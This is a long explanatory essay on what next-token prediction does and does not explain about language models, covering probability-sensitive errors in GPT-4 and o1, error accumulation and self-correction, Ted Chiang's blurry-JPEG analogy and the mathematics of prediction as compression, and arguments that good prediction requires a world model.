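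Models also tended to count more accurately when the answer was a number that people write often. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one test, then answered 30 again when there were 29. When models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common a number is in text (0.84) than with its size (0.70).

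As expected, the probability of the input had little or no effect on performance in most tasks. The main exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model can only do if the person appeared in its training data.

The theory does not explain everything. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web text the researchers searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's training data may differ from the public collections they used. Claude 3 could also decode some of the rare shifts. They also accept that any system that models text would probably favour likely text, so the results do not show that next-word prediction in particular is the cause.

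They claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that any task is impossible. They could therefore test the models in most of their experiments without asking for any working, although they knew that asking for it can raise accuracy a great deal.

### The same tests on o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Researchers could now test whether the errors would disappear when training included more than next-word prediction. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1, leaving out the largest sets of examples because the model was expensive to run.

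On the cipher test o1 did far better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still depended heavily on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. OpenAI kept o1's chain of thought hidden but reported its length, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty. On all four tasks where they varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to write more before giving an improbable answer.

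With o1, the difference between common and rare tasks almost vanished. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100 per cent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 per cent, although it used far more tokens on the second task. The researchers suspected that the tests had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On shift ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but did better with 13 when it was not.

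They offer two explanations for what remains. The bias towards probable text may affect the chain of thought as the model writes it, or the model may favour a line of reasoning because it leads to a plausible-looking answer.

Some later work on ciphers is consistent with the second explanation. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), DeepSeek's R1 decoded a message correctly, but its long chain of thought contained repeated doubts about the answer because it "does not make sense in English". *CipherBank* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including R1, made many mistakes with names in two of the harder ciphers. Names are hard to guess from the surrounding words, so models that rely on probability would be expected to make these mistakes, but the mistakes could have other causes. Neither study repeats McCoy and colleagues' comparison of probable and improbable answers,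 and the size of the effect in later models is still an open question.

### Errors that accumulate

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that generating text one token at a time dooms a model to fail on long answers. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, set out the argument in order to criticise it. If each token is wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent of one another, then

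$$P(\text{all } n \text{ tokens right}) = (1-e)^n$$

With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is right 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004 per cent of the time. For half of all 1,000-token answers to be right, e would have to be below 0.0007.

The worry that errors build up as a model generates text is older than chatbots. A model trains on text that people wrote, but when it generates, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) gives limits on the total error, which grows in proportion to the length of the text if errors don't affect later steps, and with the square of the length in the worst case.

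Critics of LeCun's formula usually attack the assumption of independence, but giving that up can make things worse. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), earlier errors raise the chance of later ones, so that the probability of failure at step t is roughly

$$q_t \approx \bar{q}(1+c_{\text{ctx}})^{t-1}$$

Here q̄ is the probability of failure when everything so far is right, and c_ctx measures how much earlier errors matter. If q̄ is 0.001 and c_ctx is 0.01, the first step fails 0.1 per cent of the time and the 500th about 14 per cent. This is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) provides some older evidence in the same direction. It found that GPT-2's estimates of the probability of long sentences were worse than one would expect from adding up its average error per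 token.

Arbuzov and colleagues object that most tokens are easy. They cite a measurement that only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and they suggest that serious errors are concentrated there. If 90 tokens out of 1,000 carry a 1 per cent risk and the others carry none, the whole answer is right 40 per cent of the time. That is better than if every token carried the risk, but under the same assumptions the figure falls to about 0.01 per cent at 10,000 tokens. To avoid this, they suppose that the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the text. That may be true of some tasks, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on a single test.

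### When a model can correct itself

The more important assumption is that an error is final. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that a model cannot roll back an early error, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes in its mathematics that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake. A model generating in the ordinary way cannot delete a token, but it can write that the third line of a calculation was wrong and continue from a corrected version. The text then contains an error but still ends with the right answer.

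A small change to LeCun's formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that at each step a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e, and a model that has gone wrong recovers with probability c. The chance that it is on the right track after n steps is

$$P_n = \frac{c}{c+e} + \frac{e}{c+e}(1-c-e)^n$$

If c is zero, this is LeCun's formula. If e is 0.01 and c is 0.2, the chance settles at about 95 per cent, however long the answer gets. If e is the same but c is only 0.001, it settles at about 9 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how often models recover, and LeCun's formula sets that rate to zero without evidence.

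Arbuzov and colleagues describe mid-answer self-correction as routine, but *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It found a clear change of approach in only about 5 per cent of R1's attempts at a set of mathematics problems, and those attempts were usually less accurate than the others. The lower accuracy is hard to interpret, because a model is more likely to change its approach on a problem it finds difficult. The count also leaves out small repairs, since it required both a verbal cue and a change in the structure of the reasoning. Still, a model that often appears to reconsider in its chain of thought is not necessarily catching its mistakes.

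Systems built around a model can also help it recover from errors. A program that fails its tests produces an error message, which an agent can read and act on. For questions with a definite answer, developers can run a model several times and take the most common result. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which this raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. The improvement is compatible with LeCun's formula, although they think otherwise. Even if only 37 per cent of attempts were right, the right answer would normally be the most common, provided that the wrong answers were all different. The method fails when a model lacks a fact and makes the same mistake every time.

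LeCun's argument holds for a long chain of unchecked steps. It would also hold for a person who wrote a thousand lines of algebra without checking any of them. An invented date in a biography produces no error message, and the paragraphs that follow may be consistent with it.

### Typical errors and the limits of ability

"It was trained to predict the next word" was a good guide to GPT-4's mistakes. Someone who knew only that, and which tasks are common online, could have guessed that GPT-4 would do worse with second-letter acronyms than with first-letter ones. GPT-4 formed the second-letter ones correctly 3 per cent of the time in 2023, but a year later o1 almost always did, while still writing one token after another. The task was therefore not impossible for a language model. The difference may be due to post-training, to the long working-out, or to both. We also can't tell from the training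 task how much a network must learn about the world to predict text well, and opponents of the comparison start from this question.

Users of a model need to be most careful when the right answer is an unlikely one, such as an unusual name or a deliberately altered quotation. The typical mistake is to give the familiar version instead, and checking that the result makes sense will not catch it. A reader checking the decoded cipher would probably accept the wrong word, "changed", and query the correct one, "chanted".

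## The blurry JPEG: language models as lossy compression

Chiang's essay also starts with a copying error that looked correct. In 2013 workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house on a Xerox machine. The original gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13.

### From the photocopier to the web

A modern photocopier scans the page, compresses the image and prints the compressed file. Lossless compression preserves the original exactly, while lossy compression preserves only an approximation. As Chiang explains, the Xerox machine used a lossy format that looks for similar regions of a page, stores one of them and prints it in place of all the others. It treated the three labels as similar, so it printed the same one in all three places. The errors were hard to notice because the numbers were printed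 sharply.

Chiang then asks the reader to imagine losing access to the internet for ever. You want to keep all the text on the web, but your server has only one per cent of the space needed. No lossless method will shrink the text that far, so you write a program that finds statistical regularities and stores those instead of the words. You can no longer search for an exact quotation, but you can add an interface that answers questions with the gist of what is on the server. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is very like this, and that we don't notice the blur because the answers come as grammatical sentences.

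On this account, invented facts are compression artefacts, like the false room sizes. Chiang writes that if an algorithm has discarded 99 per cent of the original, we should expect it to fabricate a significant part of what it generates. But text is highly redundant, so cutting its size by 99 per cent removes less than 99 per cent of the information. By Chiang's figures, the best lossless program of the time could cut a one-gigabyte sample of Wikipedia to 115 megabytes. Cutting it to 10 megabytes would mean losing about nine-tenths of those 115, but much of that could be wording, not facts.

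The compression account also explains some errors better than others. When a model gets a minor politician's birth year wrong, the right year may well have been in its training data but not been retained. But a model may also write a biography of someone who never existed if a user asks for one, and there is no original for that biography to be a poor copy of. The fault here is that the model produces fluent text whether or not it has stored anything relevant. And when a model repeats a falsehood that is common on the web, it has reproduced its training data accurately, so lossy compression doesn't explain the error.

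Chiang adds that lossy programs often fill gaps by interpolation. To restore a missing pixel, an image program averages the pixels around it. He thinks ChatGPT does the same with text. His example is a request to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, to which ChatGPT responds that it has become necessary for one "to separate his garments from their mates". But averaging two texts would not produce this sentence, which keeps the Declaration's grammar and tone and applies them to a lost sock. If that counts as interpolation, then most human parody does too.

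Chiang also uses compression to explain why people credit ChatGPT with understanding. A lossless ChatGPT would answer every question with a quotation from a web page, and we would think it only slightly better than a search engine. Because the real ChatGPT rephrases, it resembles a student who puts ideas in her own words, which teachers take as a sign of learning. This is a good reason not to treat paraphrase as proof of understanding, though it doesn't show that understanding is absent. Chiang's argument that it is absent relies on language models' mistakes in arithmetic.

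### A page of sums

Chiang gives the example of a text file containing a million worked sums. An ordinary compression program would shrink it by exploiting repeated digits and symbols, but he points out that the best method would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. That program could then reproduce every answer in the file and work out any other sum.

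Suppose every line of a file adds two random five-digit numbers. Storing the two numbers takes about 33 bits, and no method can avoid that, because they are random. A program that can't add needs about 17 more bits to store the answer, while one that can add just computes it. Over a million lines, computing the answers saves about two megabytes, and the code for addition takes up perhaps a few hundred bytes.

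Chiang extends the point to Wikipedia. A program that "knows" that force equals mass times acceleration can leave out many of the words on the physics pages, because it can reconstruct them. He therefore accepts that extreme compression could require something like understanding, but he denies that GPT-3 had reached it. He notes that GPT-3 got only about 10 per cent of five-digit sums right, and that its wrong answers suggested it did not carry the 1. It had not managed to use the explanations of carrying on the web. Chiang concludes that it had only "a superficial approximation of the real thing".

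OpenAI's researchers had noticed the same mistake in 2020 and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They thought that failing to carry suggested the model was attempting the calculation, because recalling a table of sums would not be expected to produce that particular mistake. The scores partly support both sides. Someone guessing the sum of two random five-digit numbers would be right about once in 100,000 tries, so 10 per cent is far too high for guesswork, but a system that had mastered the rule would score much higher.

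The failure shows that GPT-3, a model from 2020, had not compressed arithmetic in the best way, but it doesn't show that a system of its kind couldn't. Long sums are rare on the web, so learning to add them reduces the average loss very little, and training does little to perfect the skill.

### Would a company train on it?

Chiang also proposed a test of his comparison. Resaving a JPEG makes the picture worse each time, as does photocopying a photocopy. If ChatGPT's text is a lossy copy of the web, a model trained on that text should be worse still. He therefore predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep the output of language models out of GPT-4's training data, and said that this would unintentionally confirm the comparison.

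Chiang suggests judging a language model by whether a company is willing to use its text to train the next one. If ChatGPT's text isn't good enough to train GPT-4, it may not be good enough for us either. If a model's text is good enough for training, we should have more confidence in it, though he suspects this would take a major breakthrough. He adds that the comparison with lossy compression will no longer apply once models' output is as good as their input.

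It is to Chiang's credit that he said what would count against him, which critics who use the other comparisons seldom do. But the two possible results are not equally informative. A company might exclude model output for reasons unconnected with quality, for instance because it adds nothing new. A company that does use model output will probably select it first, keeping the programs that run and the proofs that a checker accepts. The selected text can be better than the model's average output, and nothing in photocopying corresponds to this. (Developers did go on to train models on the output of other models.)

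### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Chiang's comparison is informal, but there is also an exact mathematical connection between language models and compression. If a model gives a token probability p, an ideal code stores that token in

$$-\log_2 p \ \text{bits}$$

Suppose a weather station sends one of four tokens each day, and a model gives them the probabilities in this table. Likely tokens get shorter codes than unlikely ones.

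| Token | Probability | Code | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| sun | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| wind | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| snow | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The message "rain, rain, sun, snow" becomes 0010111, which is 7 bits long. No code is the beginning of another, so a receiver with the same table can read the message without gaps between the codes. Without a forecast, all four tokens would be equally likely and each would take 2 bits, so the message would take 8. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 as it came up would encode the message in 4 bits. A bad forecast can make a message longer than it would be with no forecast. If the station sends "snow, snow, wind, snow", the codes in the table take 12 bits instead of 8.

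Codes like these fit only probabilities such as 1/2 and 1/4 exactly. For other probabilities, engineers use arithmetic coding, which turns a whole message into a single number between 0 and 1. Each token narrows the range in which the number can lie, multiplying its width by the token's probability. For "rain, rain, sun, snow" the width falls to 1/2, then 1/4, 1/16 and 1/128. Picking out a range 1/128 wide takes about 7 bits, the same as before.

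A language model's probabilities change after every token. The sender and the receiver both run the model, and after decoding each token the receiver runs it again to get the probabilities for the next. In the earlier example of the students, "books", with a probability of 0.35, would take 1.5 bits, and "refrigerator" would take 13.3. The total for a text is the model's loss on that text, measured in bits, so training that lowers the loss also shortens the code.

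### Compressing pictures and speech with a text model

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, with an arithmetic coder. They used the combination to compress small patches of greyscale photographs and short pieces of recorded speech, which they fed to the model as strings of characters.

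Chinchilla compressed the image patches to less than half their original size, compared with about 59 per cent for PNG, a standard lossless image format. Chinchilla compressed the speech to roughly a fifth of its original size, compared with about 30 per cent for FLAC, a lossless audio format. Colour images are harder to compress this way. *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression* (2024) notes that each colour channel can be treated as a separate greyscale image, but that this has many limitations.

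These figures leave out the model, which the receiver must also have. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each set of test data was about one gigabyte. With the model included, the compressed version is about 140 times the size of the original. The method saves space only if people use one model to compress a great deal of data. The Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter set up in 2006 for compressing the Wikipedia sample, counts the size of the decompression program as well as the compressed file, so entrants can't leave out the size of a model.

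### Two things called compression

In the lossless scheme, the model is a tool for compressing texts. The compressed file is a separate string of bits containing whatever the model could not predict about a particular text, and the receiver uses those bits to recover the text exactly. In Chiang's comparison, the model's parameters are the compressed file, the web is the original, and a chatbot's answer is a rough reconstruction of part of the web, with no separate bits to correct it.

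The weather codes show how the two are connected. Suppose the receiver feeds the decoder coin tosses, with heads for 0 and tails for 1, instead of a real message. The decoder will produce "rain" half the time, "sun" a quarter of the time, and so on, which means it is sampling from the model. A chatbot is in effect a decompression program running on random bits, so there is no particular original for it to get wrong. This gives an exact meaning to the orange-juice comparison, in which sampling puts back the randomness that training took out.

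The mathematical result therefore can't establish Chiang's claim. A small model that had learned only spelling and grammar would be a decent lossless compressor of English, but nobody would call it a copy of the web. Whether a large model's parameters contain a blurred copy of the web depends on their capacity and on what they store.

### How small is the file?

Meta has published enough about its open model Llama 3.1 for a rough estimate of its compression ratio. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. If a token averages four characters (Meta gives 3.94 for English) and each character takes one byte, the training text comes to about 62 terabytes. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes. The ratio is about 77 to 1, not far from that of Chiang's imaginary server.

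The smallest version of Llama 3.1 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about as much text, so its ratio is closer to 3,800 to 1. For comparison, the example photograph in Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* shrinks from about 25 megabytes to 3 as a JPEG, a ratio of about 8 to 1, and the viewer can't tell the difference.

The estimate is crude. Repetition in the training text makes the true ratio smaller, while rounding the parameters to fewer bits, which often does little harm, makes it larger. But no plausible correction would lower the ratio enough for the model to be a lossless copy. Even if we could compress all 62 terabytes as well as the prize-winning program compressed Wikipedia, the result would be about nine times the size of the largest model.

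### How much a parameter can hold

A model's file size is only an upper limit on how much it has stored. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models store by training them on random strings of tokens. These strings contain no grammar or facts, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them.

The cost formula converts that improvement into bits. If the strings use a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each token costs 11 bits at first. If the trained model gives the right token a probability of 1/2, the cost falls to 1 bit, so the parameters must contain 10 bits of information about that token. As Morris and colleagues added more random text, the total number of bits rose and then levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. They trained hundreds of models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters.

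If the figure also held for Llama 3.1, which is a large extrapolation, the 405-billion-parameter version could hold about 180 gigabytes. Spread over its training text, that is less than a tenth of a bit per token. Even with good prediction, an average token might take about 2 bits to store, so storing the text exactly would take more than 20 times the model's capacity. Chiang was right that a model cannot contain the web word for word. But the capacity need not be spread evenly, so a model could store in full a passage that occurs thousands of times.

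Other tests have given figures lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares that figure with an earlier estimate of about 2, which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li obtained using invented facts instead of random strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar test, using random labels, that gave about 0.78. The networks in that test were tiny, and the smallest held only about 5,000 bits. The three estimates come from different data and training, but in each case capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

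That supports Chiang's explanation of invented facts, at least for obscure ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A smaller model would have to lose some of those facts, and if it still answers every question, some answers will be wrong.

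Morris and colleagues also trained models on growing amounts of ordinary text, and these results fit the JPEG comparison less well. The models memorised particular examples until their capacity was full. With still more text, they memorised less about particular examples and began to generalise, meaning that they predicted new text better. A network of fixed size thus starts to learn what the texts have in common, whereas a JPEG of fixed size only gets blurrier as one fits in more pictures. This is more than a loss of detail, although "generalise" here does not mean "understand".

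### What a JPEG file cannot do

The JPEG standard prescribes the method in advance. The software divides a picture into squares of eight by eight pixels, describes each square as a mixture of fixed wave patterns, and rounds off the amount of each pattern, usually most heavily for the finest ones. It uses the same patterns for a face and for a floor plan. A language model instead learns its patterns in training, and they may be anything that helps with prediction, from spelling to the rule for adding numbers.

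A JPEG file is also a record of one picture, and compressing a different picture requires the JPEG software. A trained model can act as both the file and the software. One can ask it about its training text, as Chiang imagines, or use it to compress new text, or even photographs and speech, as Delétang and colleagues did with Chinchilla. Nothing Chinchilla had retained about particular web pages would help much with a patch of a photograph, so it must have picked up the regularities of each patch from the part it had already processed.

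In *Contra Chiang on machine consciousness*, the philosopher Shevlin (2026) calls the comparison unhelpful because a JPEG is "a static and compressed artefact", while language models generate new analysis and even data used to improve later models. In his view, anyone who relied on the comparison too heavily would have struggled to predict reasoning models or new mathematical proofs. That is a fair objection to using the comparison for forecasting. It still works as a description of what the parameters retain from the training text, because a file can be static while the program that uses it does new things.

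### The same picture with the opposite conclusion

The programmer Willison (2023) called Chiang's essay "a brilliant analogy" the day it appeared. Many people who build language models also describe them as compression, without meaning it as a criticism. Hutter, who co-authored *Language Modeling Is Compression*, set up his prize because he thinks better compression will help to create human-level AI. In a talk in August 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used compression to explain why training on unlabelled data works. He argued that a good enough compressor, given two sets of data together, would use whatever they have in common to make both smaller. In an introductory talk that November, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, compared a model's parameters to a zip file of the internet. He added that the compression was lossy and put the ratio at about 100 to 1, as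 Chiang had.

Despite their different conclusions, Chiang and the builders both accept that a model must discard most of the detail and that the best way to save space is to find the rules behind the text. Chiang's calculator example is a fair presentation of Hutter's argument. The two sides disagree about how many of those rules models have found. The compression ratio doesn't measure this, because a file can be small either because it captures the rules or because it leaves out detail. A table of word pairs, for example, would be far smaller than Llama but contain almost no rules.

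### What Chiang has said since

Chiang was still defending the image almost two years later. When Crockett (2025), in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, asked him what he meant by it, he said that language models give "a low-resolution version of the internet". He also compared them to a person who tries to rephrase an answer they have read without really understanding it. This second comparison adds a lack of understanding to the loss of detail, since a person can forget details and still understand the subject.

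In the same interview Chiang said that models do not reason and that the problem seems fundamental to their architecture. He also addressed the suggestion that a chatbot could look things up, which would give it the original as well as the blurry copy. He said that putting a reliable tool under the control of an unreliable program does not make the program reliable. The program can indeed still misreport what it finds, but the whole system may make fewer mistakes, just as someone with a poor memory does better with an encyclopedia to hand.

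In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), he also compared ChatGPT to a phone's autocomplete, which may make good suggestions but isn't trying to say anything to anyone. In Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, he imagined a library kiosk where a customer describes a plot and a hidden librarian finds the closest book and changes all the proper nouns. He allowed that language models may not stay as close to their sources as the librarian does, but did not think this changed the ethics of claiming to be the author.

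In June 2026 the Atlantic published his essay *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*. To explain how a chatbot works, he returns to the game of repeatedly tapping the middle suggestion on a phone. If a model writes a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, he argues, nobody thinks it has created two conscious beings, and "a helpful AI chatbot" is just another character. The compression comparison would not have helped him much here, because how much detail a file has lost has no bearing on whether anything is conscious.

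One example in his new essay is hard to reconcile with his 2023 claim that anyone looking for an exact sequence in the blurry JPEG would only ever get an approximation. To show that a model produces one word at a time, he describes asking it to recite the Pledge of Allegiance. The example also appears in the abridged Chinese translation, 大湾区评论's *把AI当人看，和把Word文档当人看，没有本质区别* (2026). A model that can recite the Pledge has kept an exact sequence of 31 words.

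## The opposing view: good prediction requires a model of the world

All three comparisons treat predicting the next word as a modest task. Many people who reject the comparisons agree that language models learn by predicting words, but think the task is far harder than it sounds. They argue that predicting well requires knowledge of what the words are about.

### The last page of a detective novel

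Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known example in March 2023, when Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, interviewed him the day after OpenAI released GPT-4 (transcript in Thompson, 2023, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*). His example was a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and unclear clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that he will reveal who committed the crime, "and that person's name is". Someone who has followed the plot is much more likely to predict the name that comes next. Sutskever concludes that the better a network predicts text, the more it understands.

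The example rests on a general claim that text is "a projection of the world". People's words depend on what has happened to them and what they want, so a network that predicts those words very well must have learned something about these causes. One piece of Sutskever's evidence is that a network trained only on text will say that red is more like orange than like blue, though it has never seen a colour. He thinks visual information leaks into text slowly, so a network can learn from trillions of words what would be hard to learn from the billion or so that a person hears in a lifetime. He compares this to an exchange rate between words and pictures, but Bender and Koller use their octopus example to argue that no amount of text can make up for the lack of pictures.

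Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and once taught Sutskever, makes the argument more briefly. "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately," he said in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023). He then gave GPT-4 a riddle. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone, which is correct. But a single riddle is weak evidence, and a careful test would include altered versions in which the obvious answer is wrong. Gary Marcus, who annotated the interview in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, thinks Hinton is wrong about some of the science but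 right about what is at stake.

Nobody builds this knowledge into the network. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright writes that models start training with nothing like a dictionary and end up with a system for representing what words mean. Bender and Koller would agree about the starting point but say that the resulting system represents only which words go together.

### Perfect prediction and good average prediction

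A perfect predictor would give every possible next word exactly the right probability, but it would still sometimes guess wrong, because writers are not fully predictable. A table could do this without a model of anything only if it had a row for every text that anyone might begin, and no such table could exist, because there are about 3 × 10²³ possible runs of just five words. The argument is therefore right about a perfect predictor of any feasible size, which would have to work out most of its answers and, to get the culprit right, would need something that did the job of following the plot.

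No real model is close to perfect, however, and training rewards a low average loss, so it rewards identifying the culprit far less than a slightly better grasp of ordinary sentences. Suppose the novel is 100,000 tokens long and has six suspects. A model that cannot identify the culprit gives each name a probability of 1/6, for a loss of 1.79 on the token that names the culprit. Identifying the culprit would cut that loss to almost zero, which lowers the average over the whole book by about 0.00002. Raising the probability of every correct token by one per cent, from 0.500 to 0.505 for instance, would lower the average by about 0.01, more than 500 times as much.

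A model can also guess the culprit without following the plot. It might have learned only a few conventions of detective stories, such as that the first suspect is hardly ever guilty. If that raised the true culprit's probability from 1/6 to 1/3, the model would get nearly two-fifths of the available improvement. If the novel is famous, the culprit's name may well appear in reviews and study guides in the training text. A correct answer shows that a model has followed the plot only if the novel is new and the conventions point to somebody else.

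Supporters can reply that shortcuts improve prediction only up to a point. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a doctor's notes on a bat farmer who comes in with a cough and then "spikes a fever". A weak model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To keep improving its predictions on notes like these, a network would eventually have to form a theory of the disease.

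The example also answers the objection that a model trained on human writing can never know more than the writers. The doctors may have no idea what the disease is, but they write down what happens to their patients, and that depends on the disease, not on what the doctors know about it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever gave his own answer to this objection. He suggested asking a good enough model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. This answer is weaker because no text records what the imaginary person did, whereas the medical notes record the disease's effects and so can be used to correct a bad theory of it.

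The argument gives a good reason to expect networks to develop some kind of world model as their loss falls, but researchers have to look inside a particular network to find out how far it has got. Sutskever has since become less satisfied with the results. In a later conversation with Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A network that had learned how the world works, and not just how people usually describe it, should not generalize so much worse than people do.

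### From "is a predictor" to "is only a predictor"

A weather service can estimate the chance of rain tomorrow by looking up how often rain has fallen on that date in the past, or by simulating the movement of the air. Either method might give 30 per cent. "It predicts rain" is true of both, but someone who says "it only predicts rain" is probably thinking of the lookup method. The word "only" adds a claim about how the service reaches its answer, and neither the task nor the form of the answer is evidence for that claim.

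The blogger Scott Alexander calls this mistake a confusion of levels in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but a person working on a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Alexander admits that this analogy is "slightly off", because evolution corresponds to the companies that design the models, and they are optimising for profit. His closer parallel to next-token prediction is predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting sensory input and correcting its errors. On this theory, a child learns to add partly because adding lets her predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but once she has learned, she is simply adding.

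Alexander is right that a process's objective doesn't settle what kind of thing it produces. Evolution shaped jellyfish as well as humans to survive and reproduce, and jellyfish don't do maths. Likewise, training on prediction could produce a table of word pairs or a model of the world. Alexander goes further and writes that an AI's thinking "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours". The analogy with evolution can't establish this claim, but he also supports it with a study of how Claude determines where to end a line of text.

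An optimisation process can also leave traces in what it produces. People still like sugar more than is good for them because their ancestors seldom had enough of it. McCoy and colleagues found a similar trace in o1, which could decode most ciphers but still did better when the answer was a likely sentence. Their results are compatible with Alexander's argument.

In *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think*, Stephen Turner (2026) of the University of Virginia writes that people who call a model "just next-token prediction" might as well call a human being a wet bag of atoms, which would be accurate and useless. He draws on the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in the 1972 article "More Is Different" that knowing the fundamental laws is not enough to understand superconductivity or evolution, because each level of complexity needs its own concepts. One can describe the Earth's orbit,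 for instance, without knowing where each of its atoms is.

Turner treats prediction as the lowest level of a language model, from which more interesting patterns emerge, while Alexander treats it as the goal of training, with the mechanism underneath. Alexander's version fits the facts better, since the lowest level of a network is arithmetic on lists of numbers, and "predicts the next token" describes what the arithmetic is for. Turner's argument also proves less than he wants. A phone keyboard is made of atoms too, and nobody would describe the patterns in its suggestions atom by atom, but that isn't evidence that it can reason.

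In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call the underlying error the redescription fallacy. A critic commits it by concluding that a system lacks an ability merely because its workings can be described in humbler terms. They accept that such an argument can succeed, provided the critic also shows that no system fitting that description could have the ability.

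Some writers equate thinking with prediction. According to Newport's *When it Comes to AI*, James Somers began a New Yorker essay with a definition of thinking as using a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen. On that definition, a language model thinks if it has such a model and uses it to predict. But a sceptic can reject the definition, just as Piantadosi and Hill rejected Bender and Koller's definition of meaning.

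### Does a chatbot still predict?

In a 2026 essay in The Argument, Kelsey Piper says it is false that ChatGPT writes by guessing which word is likely to come next. Replying to an Atlantic article by Tyler Austin Harper, she says next-token prediction is just the first stage in making a chatbot. To show how a base model differs from a chatbot, she ran GPT-2's base version on her laptop. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it continued "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year", which sounds like a history book but is untrue. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", GPT-2 treated the instruction as part of the passage and went on to write about a Mrs Taylor and some old documents. Claude, given the same request, wrote a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president in 1880.

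This example vividly shows what a base model does with a question. But it exaggerates what post-training adds, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, as Piper acknowledges. A larger base model will often answer a question if the prompt begins with a few other questions and their answers. OpenAI got GPT-3 to do arithmetic this way.

Piper also asks why models can write surprising text on request if they can only produce the likeliest next token. A good enough predictor could do this too, because surprising text is what one would expect to follow such a request.

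Piper thinks that almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour comes from the later stages of training. A reader's comment under her essay makes the usual reply, that language models are next-token predictors at every stage. According to the commenter, fine-tuning shifts the probabilities, but almost all the information is already in the base model. Sutskever said something similar to Huang in 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. In his view, the network learns about the world in the first stage, and in the second its developers teach it no new knowledge but communicate "what it is that we want it to be".

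Piper and the commenter also mean different things by "predict". Suppose 70 per cent of web pages containing "the capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and the other 30 per cent with "Sydney". The best possible predictor of those pages gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, for an average loss of 0.61. Post-training that rewards true answers might change the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01. The model would then answer the question better, but its average loss on the same pages would more than double, to 1.39.

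The commenter counts a model as predicting if it gives each possible next token a probability, which it does both before and after post-training. Piper takes predicting to mean forecasting what people have written, and post-training has made the model worse at that. The model could be described as now forecasting what a helpful assistant would write, but that forecast can be checked only against the sample answers used in instruction tuning, because the assistant has written nothing else.

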